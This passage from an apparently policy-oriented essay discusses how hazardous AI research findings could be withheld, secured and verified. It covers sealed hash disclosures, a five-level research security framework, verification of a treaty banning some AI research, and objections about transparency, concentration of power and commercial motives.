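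Anthropic used this method in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found many unpatched software flaws, so Anthropic published hashes of documents describing some of them and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The hashes gave attackers no help, and once a document was released, outsiders could use its hash to confirm that Anthropic had known about the flaw at the time of the announcement.

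A hash proves only that someone had a particular file by a particular date, not that the finding in it is correct or that they made it themselves. A dishonest group could also hash 100 guesses and reveal only the one that turned out to be right, unless it had to number its hashes and eventually reveal the file behind each one.

Sealed claims would cost almost nothing and could settle later disputes about who was first. They would be less useful to a young researcher looking for a job, because an employer cannot judge the work from a 64-character string. An outside reviewer who had read the secret file could write a reference confirming the quality of the work and who had done it.

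### How much security can researchers work with?

These arrangements are of little use if someone steals the finding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for algorithmic insights. Each level adds to the measures of the levels below it and is designed to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices |
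| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted devices, sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Completely isolated sites, staff with government clearances |

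Levels 1 and 2 are close to what a well-run technology company should do anyway. Researchers would begin to notice the restrictions at level 3. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 4 and 5 would probably "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate". At level 4, staff could work remotely only from approved places and would have to report certain relationships. The company would review their social media posts and require them to take holidays so that colleagues could notice anything suspicious in their absence.

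These rules would also limit what AI systems can do. An AI assistant that can search all of a company's code might reveal a secret to an employee outside the right compartment. Level 4 bans coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. If AI agents do much of the research, the company has to put them in compartments too, and they will lose some of the advantage of having access to all of the company's work.

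The levels rest mainly on the judgement of 20 experts, and nobody has measured how much each one would slow research. But a company doesn't have to protect everything equally. Suppose that level 4 makes researchers 30% less productive. Applying it to all 1,000 researchers at a company would lose the equivalent of 300 people's work, while applying it to a team of 50 would lose the equivalent of 15. A new attack on encryption needs level 4 or 5 because the strongest intelligence services would want it, but very few people have to know how it works. Protecting a training method that hundreds of engineers use every day would slow research much more.

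### An international ban on some AI research

The strictest proposal would stop researchers from making some hazardous findings at all. Scher, who works at MIRI, examines how governments could verify compliance with the research limits in a treaty that he and colleagues drafted in 2025. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, before they know how to do so safely. It would control AI chips and research that makes advanced AI more capable.

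Controlling chips alone might not work for long. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, developers limited to today's computing power could do 27 times as much with it after three years. The real gain might be smaller, but nobody could count on that. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements of the past decade helped mainly at large scale, which the treaty would prevent.

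Scher catalogues 28 ways to check that people are complying, or at least to make cheating harder:

- Eight concern secret projects. They include spying, interviews with researchers, search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. As a model for rewards, he cites an American programme for reporting financial crime that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Twelve concern known organisations such as OpenAI. Inspectors could work there full-time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could also read the company's code and report only violations, so that inspectors would not see its other secrets.
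- Five concern known AI chips. Inspectors could check large training runs for new methods, which would stop a small secret laboratory from using its discoveries on a big, legal cluster.
- Three aim to keep existing methods, and AI systems that can do research, from spreading.

He thinks whistleblowers and spying would be the best ways to find secret projects, and that automated checks would be best for known organisations. Governments could start some of this quickly, but checking what chips are doing needs much more research.

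Secret data centres would be the hardest problem. Many useful experiments need only a few chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A secret project currently also needs skilled people, who might reveal it, but it may need only the chips once AI can do the research.

A ban would still discourage most researchers, because few would risk prison and investors would stay away. Scher guesses that effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's work would take 10 to 100 years. He calls this estimate speculative, and progress might slow much less if AI agents replaced the missing researchers. He is also unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

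He also does not say exactly which research should be illegal, although the harm a ban would do depends heavily on that. MIRI's own staff could not tell in advance which ideas about safety would also make AI more capable. A broad ban could stop useful safety research, but researchers could get around a narrow one by renaming forbidden work.

### Objections to restrictions

Restrictions make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers still have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator therefore cannot check a company's safety claims as an accountant checks its books, and other experts need to see the evidence and argue about what it means.

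Companies could publish evidence about risk while withholding instructions that others could copy. That works fairly well for an attack on encryption, since outsiders mainly need to know which systems to replace. It is harder for research that speeds up AI development. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

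A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version of a report in which METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason not to publish the evidence did not justify keeping it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access would let elected politicians question the company, although they would need independent experts to help them understand the answers.

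Another objection is that secrecy concentrates power. A company that withholds a training method can keep using it to build better models while others cannot. Telling the government reduces the company's advantage but gives the secret to an organisation with its own interests. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into other people's, so it may want to keep a weakness secret, as it did with differential cryptanalysis. Companies could reduce this danger by reporting weaknesses to agencies that focus on defence in several countries. Scher warns that governments could also use the tools that enforce a research ban to spy on people, suppress legitimate science or repress political opponents.

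Academics, especially those who could not get a clearance because of their nationality, would lose access to important work. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could share some knowledge only with other scientists. But someone would have to choose the readers and run the system, and no American agency was willing to do so for the bird flu papers. Part-time arrangements like the one at the Heilbronn Institute could let a small, carefully chosen group of academics work on secret problems and still publish. The best protection for everyone else is to keep the list of restricted findings short.

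Restrictions might also drive research underground. Even if a ban cut research by 90% or more, as Scher expects, those who continued would include the people least willing to follow rules, and perhaps governments with secret programmes. They would have no outside critics and little reason to report an accident. This is a stronger argument against banning research than against withholding findings, because researchers who can legally continue their work have less need to hide it.

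Finally, companies can use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster competitors could make AI more dangerous and would hurt Anthropic's business, so the explanation fits either a safety motive or a commercial one. Byrne wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

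An outside reviewer could test such claims by asking what harm the company expects, whom it has warned, when it will publish and whether it has given anything up. A company that calls a training method too dangerous to share but keeps using it in its own products has given up very little. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly paused their research on breaking encryption, which makes their safety reasons for withholding that work easier to believe.
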